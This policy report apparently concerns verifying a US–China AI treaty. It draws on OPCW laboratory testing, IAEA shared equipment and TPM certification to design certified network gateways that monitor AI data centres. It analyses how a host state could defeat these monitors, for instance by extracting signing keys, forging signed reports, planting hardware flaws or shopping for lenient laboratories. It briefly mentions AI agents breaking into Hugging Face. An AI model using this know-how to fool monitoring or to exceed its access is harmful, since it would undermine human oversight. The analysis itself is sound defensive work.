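The closest working precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China both belong to it. The OPCW has its own laboratory but also sends samples to national laboratories, many of them military.

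The OPCW sends real samples only to laboratories it has designated. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists three conditions for designation. The laboratory must be accredited for this kind of analysis, normally under ISO/IEC 17025. It must have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and its last three results must be three As, or two As and a B. It must normally take a test every calendar year. If a laboratory does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

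In a proficiency test, laboratories have to identify chemicals that the organisers added to samples. They have 15 days from opening the samples to report results, according to a British government scientist in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The test that ended in March 2026 used seven chemicals. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D.

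The grading also considers evidence and false positives. A Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it did not supply enough data to support any of them. In the previous test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six chemicals but failed because it also reported one that the organisers judged a false positive, according to OPCW (2025). A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take another test.

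The United States and China each have two designated laboratories. China's belong to the Research Institute of Chemical Defence and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The American ones are a US Army laboratory and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Each of the four took part in three of the six tests held from 2023 to 2025. The Chinese laboratories earned an A every time, while the American laboratories earned five As and a B. Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan also have designated laboratories.

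Inspectors usually split a sample into eight portions, according to an explainer from the OPCW laboratory. They give one to the inspected state for reference, analyse two on site and keep five in case they need outside analysis. If they do, at least two designated laboratories each analyse the sample. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories, and the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says the organisation does not publicly disclose which ones contribute to a particular activity. A government that wanted a false result would therefore have to influence at least two laboratories, possibly without knowing which ones.

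An AI treaty could copy much of this. A neutral official could pick gateways at random, send them to two or more laboratories and leave one with the host. But gateways from the same production line can differ, unlike portions of a well-mixed liquid. If one laboratory found an extra chip and another didn't, both could be right, so they would have to exchange units before concluding that they disagreed.

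The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides a model for unit checks. The inspected state may examine inspectors' equipment when it arrives and refuse any item that does not match the approved description. A host could have the same right when a gateway arrives from abroad.

### Why finding a flaw is harder than identifying a chemical

A laboratory testing for sarin knows how sarin behaves in its instruments. It compares the sample with a database, which held records of about 5,000 compounds when the OPCW laboratory wrote its explainer. Chemists can also face unknowns, because a factory might be making a chemical that isn't in the database. But no database can include chip flaws that nobody has thought of, and a supplier that plants a flaw can study the published tests and design the flaw to pass them.

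If two competent chemical laboratories find no sarin in a sample, it probably contains none above the amount their instruments can detect. When two chip laboratories find no flaw, the evidence is weaker, because it shows only that their methods did not find one. For example, evaluators repeatedly passed the Infineon chips that had the EUCLEAK flaw.

Chips are easier than chemical samples in one respect, because a laboratory can often prove that it has found a flaw. If it claims to have extracted the gateway's signing key, the other side can choose a message for the laboratory to sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A chemical laboratory has no equally simple way to prove that it did not contaminate its own sample.

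### Equipment that the IAEA shares with the states it inspects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It sometimes shares monitoring equipment with a plant's operator, a national authority or a regional one such as Euratom, which inspects nuclear material in the European Union. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, explain how the IAEA approved such arrangements at the time:

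1. The IAEA tries to take part in the design early, because it can be expensive or even impossible to add protection against false data later.
2. It analyses the instrument's vulnerabilities before authorising it, and then analyses them again for the way the partners will use it.
3. The Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves each sharing arrangement.
4. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner cannot open it unless the IAEA is present.
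5. The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.

The IAEA assumes that its opponent has the resources of a state, knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of the enclosure. According to Tolk and Zendel, partners frustrated by the restrictions often ask "Why don't you trust us?", but the IAEA has to treat them as potential adversaries unless its Director General orders otherwise. A specification for the gateway could start from the same assumptions about an attacker.

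A treaty should also copy the second vulnerability analysis, because a gateway that passes every laboratory test could still be unsafe in a building where the host controls the power and the cables. The joint laboratory could certify the design, and a team from both countries could then approve each way of installing it.

The rule on patches would be harder to copy. If American officials installed patches on a gateway in Inner Mongolia, China would worry about hidden shutdown commands, so both states would have to approve each patch. The IAEA also avoids sharing its measurements until the operator has made its declaration, because an operator who saw them first could adjust its figures to exploit measurement error. This precaution matters less for the gateway because hashes have no measurement error and the host can calculate them itself.

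Two inspectorates can also rely on the same developer. The EU's Joint Research Centre has developed safeguards technology for both Euratom and the IAEA. But the two are partners, so this is only weak evidence that American and Chinese agencies could share a developer.

### A proficiency test with seeded faults

The OPCW's way of testing laboratories would suit modules better than its way of testing samples, because whoever sets a proficiency test knows the answers. Before a joint laboratory could evaluate real products, it would have to find faults that someone had deliberately built into gateways. The test might work as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

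1. An American team and a Chinese team each secretly prepare 15 gateways. Ten have one fault each and five have none.
2. A laboratory in a third country confirms that every fault works and relabels the gateways so that nobody can tell which team prepared them.
3. The joint laboratory receives all 30 gateways, the specification, the source code and the chip layouts, and has 90 days to examine them.
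4. For every fault it reports, the laboratory must provide a demonstration that the third-country laboratory can repeat. It gets no credit for a suspicion that it cannot support.
5. A false alarm means failure, but a real flaw that neither team planted does not count as a false alarm.

The 20 faults could be divided into four groups of five. The first group would be changes to a gateway's circuit board, such as an extra chip or a break in the mesh. The second would be changes to its firmware that make it skip packets to one address or accept an old update. The third would be cryptographic faults, such as predictable random numbers in signatures, and the fourth would be changes inside the chips.

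The calculation for the drilling trials also applies here, under the same assumptions. If the laboratory finds all *n* faults, its true detection rate is at least 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95 per cent confidence. A few misses reduce this lower bound considerably.

| Faults found out of 20 | Detection rate supported at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 19 | At least 78% |
| 18 | At least 72% |
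| 10 | At least 30% |

A single overall score could hide a serious weakness. A laboratory that found every fault in three of the groups but none of the changes inside chips would score 75 per cent. The test should therefore have a pass mark for each group. Even then, finding all five faults in a group supports a detection rate of only 55 per cent. To support 90 per cent, the laboratory would have to find 29 faults of that kind in a row, which would probably take several years of tests. If the laboratory raised no false alarms on the ten gateways without faults, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

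These scores would measure how likely inspectors are to recognise a bad unit, which the two governments need to know to decide how many units to sample. But the scores apply only to faults like those in the test. Neither government would plant its best secret attack, since that would reveal it to the other, so the true detection rate for the most dangerous flaws is likely to be lower than the score.

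A laboratory that knows it is being tested also has a strong incentive to report what it finds. The governments could therefore check its honesty by occasionally asking a supplier to submit a faulty gateway as if it were an ordinary product. This would catch a laboratory that routinely ignored faults, but not one that reported every fault except the one its own government had told it to ignore.

The OPCW's rules suggest a way to find laboratories to help run such tests. Under OPCW (1997), a laboratory that properly prepares the samples or evaluates the results receives an A for that test. Only one such A can count among its last three results, so it must still take part in tests as an ordinary participant. The same rule would let competent laboratories take turns checking the seeded gateways.

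American and Chinese engineers could develop these faults together before their governments agreed on a treaty. Research of this kind already has some support in both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European authors, discusses how to advance verification research that both sides trust. It covers approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Shih, Song and colleagues think that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. A seeded-fault test would be a fairly safe first project, because neither side would have to show the other an AI model or a working data centre.

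### Updates, disputes and withdrawn certificates

After approving a gateway, the two states would still need to approve its security patches. When the supplier writes a patch, the joint laboratory should review the changed source code. Each side should then compile the code separately and check that the resulting files are identical, which shows that they came from the reviewed code. If both states sign the patch, data centres in both countries can install it on the same day. Their approval would have to be provisional, because revalidation under FIPS 140-3 can take much longer than writing a patch.

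One state might refuse to sign a patch because it is secretly using the flaw that the patch would fix. The treaty could set a deadline of, say, 14 days. After that, reports from unpatched gateways would no longer be enough to show compliance, and both hosts would have to allow extra inspections. A state that delayed the patch would then gain much less from the flaw.

Withdrawing a certificate raises a similar problem. If either state could do it alone, a host could end its own monitoring by declaring the gateway unsafe. If both had to agree, a state that was exploiting a flaw could keep the certificate in force. Suspension, which the OPCW uses for laboratories, would be a compromise. Either state could stop new installations by demonstrating an attack at the joint laboratory. Existing gateways would keep running, with more frequent random challenges and inspections, and the supplier would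 have to fix or replace them by a set date. Full withdrawal would need the consent of both states or a decision by an arbitrator.

If the laboratories disagree about an attack, the one that claims to have found it should repeat it on a gateway both sides have picked. If the attack works, the dispute is over. If it fails, a laboratory in a third country could try. The OPCW gave participants in its latest test two weeks to comment on their preliminary results, and a treaty could set a similar limit so that neither side could drag out a dispute.

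A newly discovered flaw also casts doubt on old reports. If the host could have extracted the signing key at any time in the past year, it could have signed false hashes since then. The laboratory should work out which firmware versions had the flaw, and the verifying state should then challenge more of the records from that period. The host would have to keep the underlying data long enough for those challenges.

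### Who learns of a flaw first

The first government to learn of a flaw could use it before anyone writes a patch. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require suppliers of network hardware and software in China to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules also encourage researchers to report flaws, and forbid them to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. A Chinese engineer in a joint laboratory might therefore break the rules by telling an American colleague about a flaw found there.

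China also has reason to worry about American agencies, which may keep some flaws secret. Officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the supplier about a flaw or keep it for intelligence or law enforcement. The best-known case is EternalBlue, a method of attacking Windows that the National Security Agency is widely reported to have kept secret for years. Hackers published it in April 2017, and the WannaCry attack used it the following month, disrupting hospitals in Britain.

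The treaty should override both countries' rules on handling flaws when the flaw is in a module. It could require the joint laboratory to tell both governments and the supplier about a flaw at the same time, and to publish the details once the gateways have the patch. Until then, both governments could exploit the flaw at home, but each would know that the other could do so, and would therefore rely less on the reports. Simultaneous notice would not help if an agency found a flaw through its own research and told nobody. The treaty could forbid that, but the ban would be very hard to enforce.

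The planned US–China channel for AI incidents might also carry warnings about flaws in treaty modules. Such a flaw differs from an AI incident, but the same officials could handle both.

### How long a certificate stays meaningful

FIPS 140-3 validations and Chinese cryptography certificates usually last five years, which looks too long for the gateway's firmware because AI systems are quickly getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, estimates that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months.

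If that rate continued, capabilities would increase about 2.3-fold in six months and about 4,000-fold (12 doublings) in five years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last five years, and doubling capability need not double the number of flaws found. Still, a laboratory's failure to find a flaw in 2026 would be little evidence that an AI system could not find one in 2031. The host could keep a copy of the firmware and search it again with every new model.

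The joint laboratory could use the same tools to search the firmware again every six months, with American and Chinese engineers each using their own country's best models. The firmware's certificate would lapse if the laboratory missed a search. Better AI would probably threaten the enclosure more slowly, since an attacker still has to drill through it without breaking the mesh, and practising on real units takes time and money. But AI could help an attacker interpret measurements of power use or timing, such as those that exposed the EUCLEAK flaw. The laboratory should therefore repeat those measurements perhaps once a year, more often than the drilling trials.

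## Would joint laboratories open module supply beyond the chip makers?

Joint laboratories would probably bring new suppliers of network gateways into the market, provided the two governments also committed to buying from those suppliers. The laboratories would do much less for modules that sit beside an AI chip, because even a certified outside company cannot build one without the chip maker's help. Both judgements are inferences from other markets, mainly that for Trusted Platform Modules, which are security chips that companies have been building to an open specification for about 25 years.

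A data centre in Texas that needs a sealed gateway would normally choose a supplier it knows. If the specification is public and both governments accept a joint laboratory's certificate, the data centre could buy from a company it has never heard of. New companies would then have a reason to enter the market, and neither state would have to rely on a chip maker for the treaty's instruments. Chip makers have a conflict of interest because they sell to the data centres that the treaty would monitor. China would also object to a gateway from Nvidia, and the United States to one from Huawei.

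### What certification did for Trusted Platform Modules

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, stores keys and signs reports on the software a computer loaded at startup. An industry alliance published the first TPM specification in 2001, and its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, still maintains the specification. Version 2.0 became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in 2015. China and the United States both voted for it, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015).

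Certification came later, partly because the early specifications were ambiguous, and the first separate TPM chip passed only at the end of 2009. Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client TPM Certification* (2015) describes two requirements. First, the manufacturer must run the group's automated tests on its own product and submit the results. The group checks that the results show a pass, but does not check that the manufacturer ran the tests on that product. Second, the manufacturer must obtain a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ against the group's protection profile. A treaty could copy the second requirement, but a verifying state would be unlikely to accept tests run only by the supplier.

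Certification does not appear to have attracted many new companies to making TPMs. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) found 85 certificates for TPM 2.0 products up to 2023, counting both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, and four companies held them all. Infineon and STMicroelectronics had 30 each, Nuvoton had 23, and Microsoft had two for virtual TPMs, which are software. After eight years of certification, only three companies had certified chips.

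TPMs didn't need a certificate to succeed either. Intel and AMD build TPM functions into their processors' firmware, so computers with those processors don't need a separate chip. Svenda and colleagues found no certificate for either company's version. ABI Research's *Challenges & Opportunities in the TPM Market* lists such built-in versions as one reason the market for separate chips is shrinking, and adds that cloud companies increasingly use their own security chips or open designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan. If a treaty specification allowed built-in modules, the chip makers could likewise end up supplying most of them.

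Some newcomers have entered the market since 2023. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified a TPM from the Chinese company Nations Technologies, also known as Nationz, in October 2024, according to *NS350 v30 (TPM Firmware 30.30.9220.9488)* (2024). A French laboratory evaluated the chip at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4, one level below the gateway's target, according to the reissued certificate (ANSSI, 2025). ABI Research's *Product, Pricing & Manufacturing Analysis of Hardware-Based Trusted Platform Modules* (2026) now lists Nations and its partner NSING together as one of six major suppliers. So a Chinese company can build to an open specification and satisfy a Western agency, although the certificate does not show who bought the chip.

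Many more companies have shown some interest. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG TPM Vendor ID Registry* (2026) lists 30 names with identifiers for real products, including Huawei, Ant Group and Rockchip. But a company can get an identifier without certifying anything, and some of the names are old ones.

PSA Certified, a scheme for connected devices, has more suppliers. It lists 301 certifications from 116 companies, or fewer than three per company, compared with about 21 per company for TPMs. The products include chips for cameras and sensors, which sell into many separate markets, and the scheme's lower levels have less demanding requirements than EAL4+. Many of the companies were also selling chips before they applied. The comparison suggests that schemes have more suppliers when certificates are easier to obtain and demand is varied, but neither condition would hold for a treaty gateway.

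### What buyers' mandates and import rules did

Microsoft is responsible for much of the demand for TPMs. In 2021 it made support for TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement for Windows 11, Ye reports in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*. Many users in China could not upgrade because their computers had no TPM. Ye dates China's ban on foreign TPMs to 1999, two years before the first TPM specification, so the date presumably refers to China's general rules on cryptography.

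Those rules did more than any certificate to determine who could sell in China. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a conference presentation, lists TPM chips among the products that needed Chinese certification before anyone could sell or use them there, and says the law allowed no foreign encryption products. *INFO* (kurtsh, 2019), a blog post relaying answers from Microsoft staff, reports that TPM 2.0 had been approved in China since 2015. Both accounts can be true if China accepted the standard but wanted Chinese companies to make the chips. According to the same post, Microsoft's Surface computers used a Nationz chip only in China.

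Server makers adapted in a similar way. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* states that the server's built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China. Customers there can add a card with either a Nationz TPM or a Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), China's own equivalent.

The TCM has its own interface standard, *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), and a separate standard for testing compliance, State Cryptography Management's *Trusted computing* (2012). China kept the TCM even though the TPM specification allowed Chinese algorithms such as SM2 and SM3, which Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) includes. China might therefore still want a national module even if the gateway specification included the SM algorithms.

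Using the same standard did not make the chips interchangeable either. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page warns that a Nationz TPM in some Dell servers does not work with an encryption function in ESXi, VMware's software for running several virtual computers on one machine. A gateway could likewise meet the specification but fail because the data centre's software did not support it. Joint laboratories should therefore test each gateway with the equipment it will be connected to.

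Nationz seems to have had a protected home market years before it had a Western certificate. This suggests that guaranteed sales did more than certification to bring it into the business, although no source shows what the company would have done without the import rules. Certification may have mattered more for selling abroad. European certificates did not get foreign TPM makers into the Chinese market, so a treaty would have to guarantee each country's makers access to the other's market.

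### The cost of a certificate and of the wait

Menting (2025), in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, estimates that a FIPS 140-3 validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. The estimate is for hardware security modules, which resemble the gateway more than most products do. It includes NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants, but doesn't break down the total. There seems to be no comparable public figure for a Chinese certificate, so the calculation below assumes another $200,000. The American validation could also cost more if the gateway needs level 4 drilling tests.

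The wait may now be shorter than Menting's range, because NIST's queue has shrunk since July 2025. A new company that kept ten engineers at $200,000 a year each while it waited, with no other product for them to work on, would spend another $3 million over 18 months or $5 million over 30.

| Gateways sold | Two certificates, per gateway | 18-month wait, per gateway | 30-month wait, per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
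| 1,000 | $400 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $40 | $300 | $500 |
| 100,000 | $4 | $30 | $50 |

On these assumptions, the wait costs about 7 to 12 times as much as the certificates. If the company had to finish one country's process before starting the other's, it would wait twice as long. A joint laboratory whose report both national bodies accept would save the company part of one $200,000 fee and could save it $3 million to $5 million by removing the second wait. An established company would gain less, because its engineers could work on something else while it waited.

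Data centres could easily afford even the highest figures in the table. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips costs $6 billion, so an extra $5,400 on each gateway would hardly matter. But a new company has to spend $5.4 million before it knows whether the treaty will last or anyone will buy its product. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of selling anything, it needs a profit of $18 million from those sales, before subtracting certification costs, to break even on average.

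The two governments could reduce that risk by promising to buy a minimum number of gateways from each of the first few suppliers to pass. Without such a promise, the first certified supplier could win most of the orders while the others waited. Menting expects the backlog to give this kind of advantage to hardware security companies that already have certificates. The governments could also reserve part of the first order for later entrants, but some sites would then be equipped late.

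Suppliers would also need a reason to stay in the market. According to ABI Research, the major TPM companies' revenues fell between the 2023 and 2025 financial years. After the first installations, sales of treaty gateways would depend on replacements and new data centres, but suppliers would still have to write patches and pay for new reviews. Annual maintenance payments would probably keep more of them in business than a single large purchase.

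### What the chip maker still controls

How much a certificate helps an outside company depends on what its module must connect to. A power meter needs the least integration with other equipment. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use, so inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Data centres could add these sensors to existing equipment, and many instrument companies could presumably make them. But inspectors would need a good model of how much power a given AI task should use on a given cluster, and building one is still an open research problem. The chip maker probably has the best data for such a model.

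Joint laboratories would help most with gateways on ordinary network links, which also need little from the chip maker. A new supplier of these gateways mainly lacks a reputation and a purchase order.

The links between AI chips are harder to reach. Baker and colleagues think network taps could be added to existing chips, but they expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware near the chip. If a chip maker uses a proprietary format for these links, an outside company would need the documentation to interpret what its tap records. The chip maker could refuse to share it, or change the format in the next generation of chips so that a certified tap could no longer read the data.

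A guarantee processor depends even more on the chip maker, for physical space, memory access and perhaps signed firmware. A joint laboratory could confirm that the processor works with a sample chip, but it couldn't make Nvidia or Huawei sign the firmware for every later chip. A data centre would also have good reason to buy the chip maker's own module if fitting an independent one let the chip maker void the warranty on an expensive server.

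*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip designs and network layouts differ between AI developers, so verification mechanisms have to be adaptable. A company that wanted to supply modules for every major chip would have to negotiate with each maker and certify each version.

The treaty could deal with much of this by having each government require its own chip makers to publish the interfaces that modules use, sign approved firmware within a fixed time, honour warranties on servers with certified modules, and give notice before changing a format. Chip makers would probably object that the documentation reveals trade secrets. A joint laboratory could help by holding the sensitive documentation and testing modules against it without showing it to suppliers, though the chip maker would then have to trust the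 laboratory's staff from both countries.

Factories are the hardest barrier to remove. O'Gara and colleagues describe AI hardware supply as highly concentrated, with TSMC making the chips, Nvidia designing them and ASML among the few makers of production equipment. A gateway doesn't need TSMC's most advanced processes, so its designers would have more factories to choose from. But both governments would have to accept the factory, and most TPM production is still in the Asia-Pacific region, according to ABI Research. If new gateway companies all bought chips from one or two plants, certifying their designs would add few independent supply chains.

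### Choosing the laboratory

A larger market would also need more laboratory work. If suppliers choose and pay their own laboratories, a laboratory that finds many faults may lose customers to one that finds few. NIST's penalty points discourage careless work, but they apply only to errors that somebody notices.

Suppose a gateway has a serious flaw. Four of the five approved laboratories each have an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and the fifth has a 40 per cent chance. If the governments assign the laboratory at random, the flaw has a 28 per cent chance of getting through. If the supplier knows which laboratory is lenient and picks it, that chance rises to 60 per cent.

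Even five equally good laboratories would not solve the problem if a supplier could apply to each in turn, withdraw its application after every failure and show the governments only the pass. If each laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a flaw, and they search independently, the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent.

Suppliers could instead pay into a common fund, and the two governments could pick a laboratory at random after registering each application. Any failure would stay on the product's record until the supplier fixed the cause. A supplier could still appeal against a false finding, but the appeal laboratory would see the first report. If there were only one joint laboratory, suppliers could not shop around, but it could become slow or expensive without losing business.

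The reports should also be more informative than those for TPMs. Svenda and colleagues searched the public certification documents of selected TPMs but found no information on how manufacturers had changed their cryptographic code after researchers discovered flaws. A data centre could not tell from such documents whether a newer certified gateway had fixed an older one's weakness.

### Several designs or one

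A single supplier's mistake can spread widely. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) showed that an attacker could recover private keys from an STMicroelectronics TPM by measuring how long it took to sign. The chip had a Common Criteria certificate that was supposed to cover this kind of attack. The paper named one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues compared firmware versions and found six in the same chip family. If that chip had been the only one approved for treaty gateways, a host could have forged reports at every site.

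Different suppliers can make similar mistakes, though. Intel's firmware TPM had the same kind of timing weakness, and the researchers found smaller timing leaks in chips from Infineon and Nuvoton. Svenda and colleagues later found more leaks in TPMs from three suppliers. In some Intel versions, an attacker can work out the key from only nine signatures, without measuring anything. Updating the firmware does not protect a key whose signatures someone has already collected. This would be especially serious for a gateway, because it sends the verifying state signed reports all day.

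More designs also give a cheating host more to choose from. Suppose each design independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets the host forge reports.

| Arrangement | Chance that the host can forge reports at a given site |
|---|---|
| One approved design | 10% |
| Five designs, and the host chooses | 41% |
| Five designs, and a random draw chooses | 10% |
| Two of the five on each link, and the host chooses the pair | 8% |
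| Two of the five on each link, and a random draw chooses the pair | 1% |

With five designs, the chance that all five have such a flaw is only 0.001 per cent, so the treaty's monitoring is very unlikely to fail completely. But a host that wants to hide one cluster needs only one weak gateway. If it can buy whichever certified model it likes, a larger market makes cheating easier. The treaty would therefore have to restrict the free choice of supplier that the argument for open supply depends on, at least by making the final selection at random.

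Putting two gateways from different suppliers on each link makes better use of a varied supply, because the host would have to fool both in the same way. The real benefit would be smaller than the table suggests, because designs built to the same specification are not fully independent, as the TPM flaws show. A second gateway would also increase the host's risk of leaks. If each design had an independent 10 per cent chance of leaking readable traffic to the other side, using two would raise the risk at each link from 10 to 19 per cent, unless the host could check everything they sent out.

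Each government would also have to examine every design. If a thorough review takes ten engineers six months, and a state has only ten engineers it trusts with the work, reviewing five designs would take two and a half years. Dividing the engineers among all five at once would not shorten the total time, and a rushed review could miss flaws.

Three approved designs look like a reasonable start. One state could review all three in 18 months under the same assumptions, and if a flaw forced one off the market, two would remain to pair on each link. At least one design should come from an American supplier and at least one from a Chinese supplier, and no two should use the same security chip. The governments could approve more designs as their review teams grew.
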